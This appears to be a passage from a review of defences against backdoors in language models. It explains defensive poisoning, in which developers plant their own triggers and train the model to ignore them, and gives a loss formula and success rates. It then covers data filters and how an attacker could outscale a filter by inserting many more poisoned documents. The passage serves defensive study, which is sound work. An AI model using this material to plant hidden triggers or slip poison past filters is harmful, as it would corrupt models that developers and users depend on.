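In defensive poisoning, developers plant their own backdoors and then train the model to ignore them. Kim and Lee added four short nonsense triggers to the training data, each appearing in 1% of the examples and paired with a meaningless sequence of words. The method relies on the model representing the attacker's trigger and the developers' triggers similarly, so that unlearning the known ones also removes the unknown one.

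The second stage uses the 128 clean examples, with and without the developer's triggers. Its loss is

L = −log p(y | x) − λ log σ(p(y | x_d) / p(y_d | x_d))

where x is a clean instruction and y its proper response, x_d is the instruction with a defensive trigger, and y_d is the meaningless response. The first term preserves normal behaviour. The second rewards the model for preferring the proper response when the trigger is present. If the proper response is a tenth as likely as the meaningless one, −log σ(0.1) is 0.64, and if it is four times as likely, −log σ(4) is 0.02.

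The defence reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% for all four triggers, and it needed no knowledge of the trigger or payload and no clean reference model. It also reduced ordinary ability on a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, which properly handled an average of 78% of instructions after the defence, compared with 82% for the poisoned models and 90% for a model trained on clean data.

The results are consistent with a shared representation, though success rates alone cannot confirm it. The defence has to begin while the developer still controls the fine-tuning data, so it cannot help someone who downloads a finished model. Kim and Lee tested words, sentences, sentence structure and style, but not whole topics. Their attacker controlled a fifth of the dataset, far more than the poisoned share in the pretraining experiments. A more weakly learned backdoor might be easier to remove, but it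 might also be less similar to the developer's own.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes poisoned examples before the model learns from them. For classifiers, a developer can look for words that appear suspiciously often with one label. Kim and Lee note that this does not work for text generation, where the examples have no labels. Other methods group the training examples by the activations they produce and look for an unusual cluster. These methods require the training data, which most people who download models don't have.

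Kim and Lee's results show the weakness of filters based on improbable wording. They tested a defence that deletes any word whose removal makes the prompt much more probable. It works moderately well against a rare token but poorly against a natural sentence, where no single word stands out. It can also damage ordinary text. When the payload was a refusal and the trigger a rare token, the defence raised the refusal rate on Qwen3-8B from 42% to 61%. A perplexity filter on training data would also struggle with poison written as ordinary prose, such as Hu and colleagues' declarations.

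Even so, a filter can help without catching every poisoned document. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger and 100 were too few, so a filter that caught 60% of the 250 would have prevented it. But if the attacker expected the filter and inserted 2,500 documents, it would have to catch 96% of them to leave only 100.
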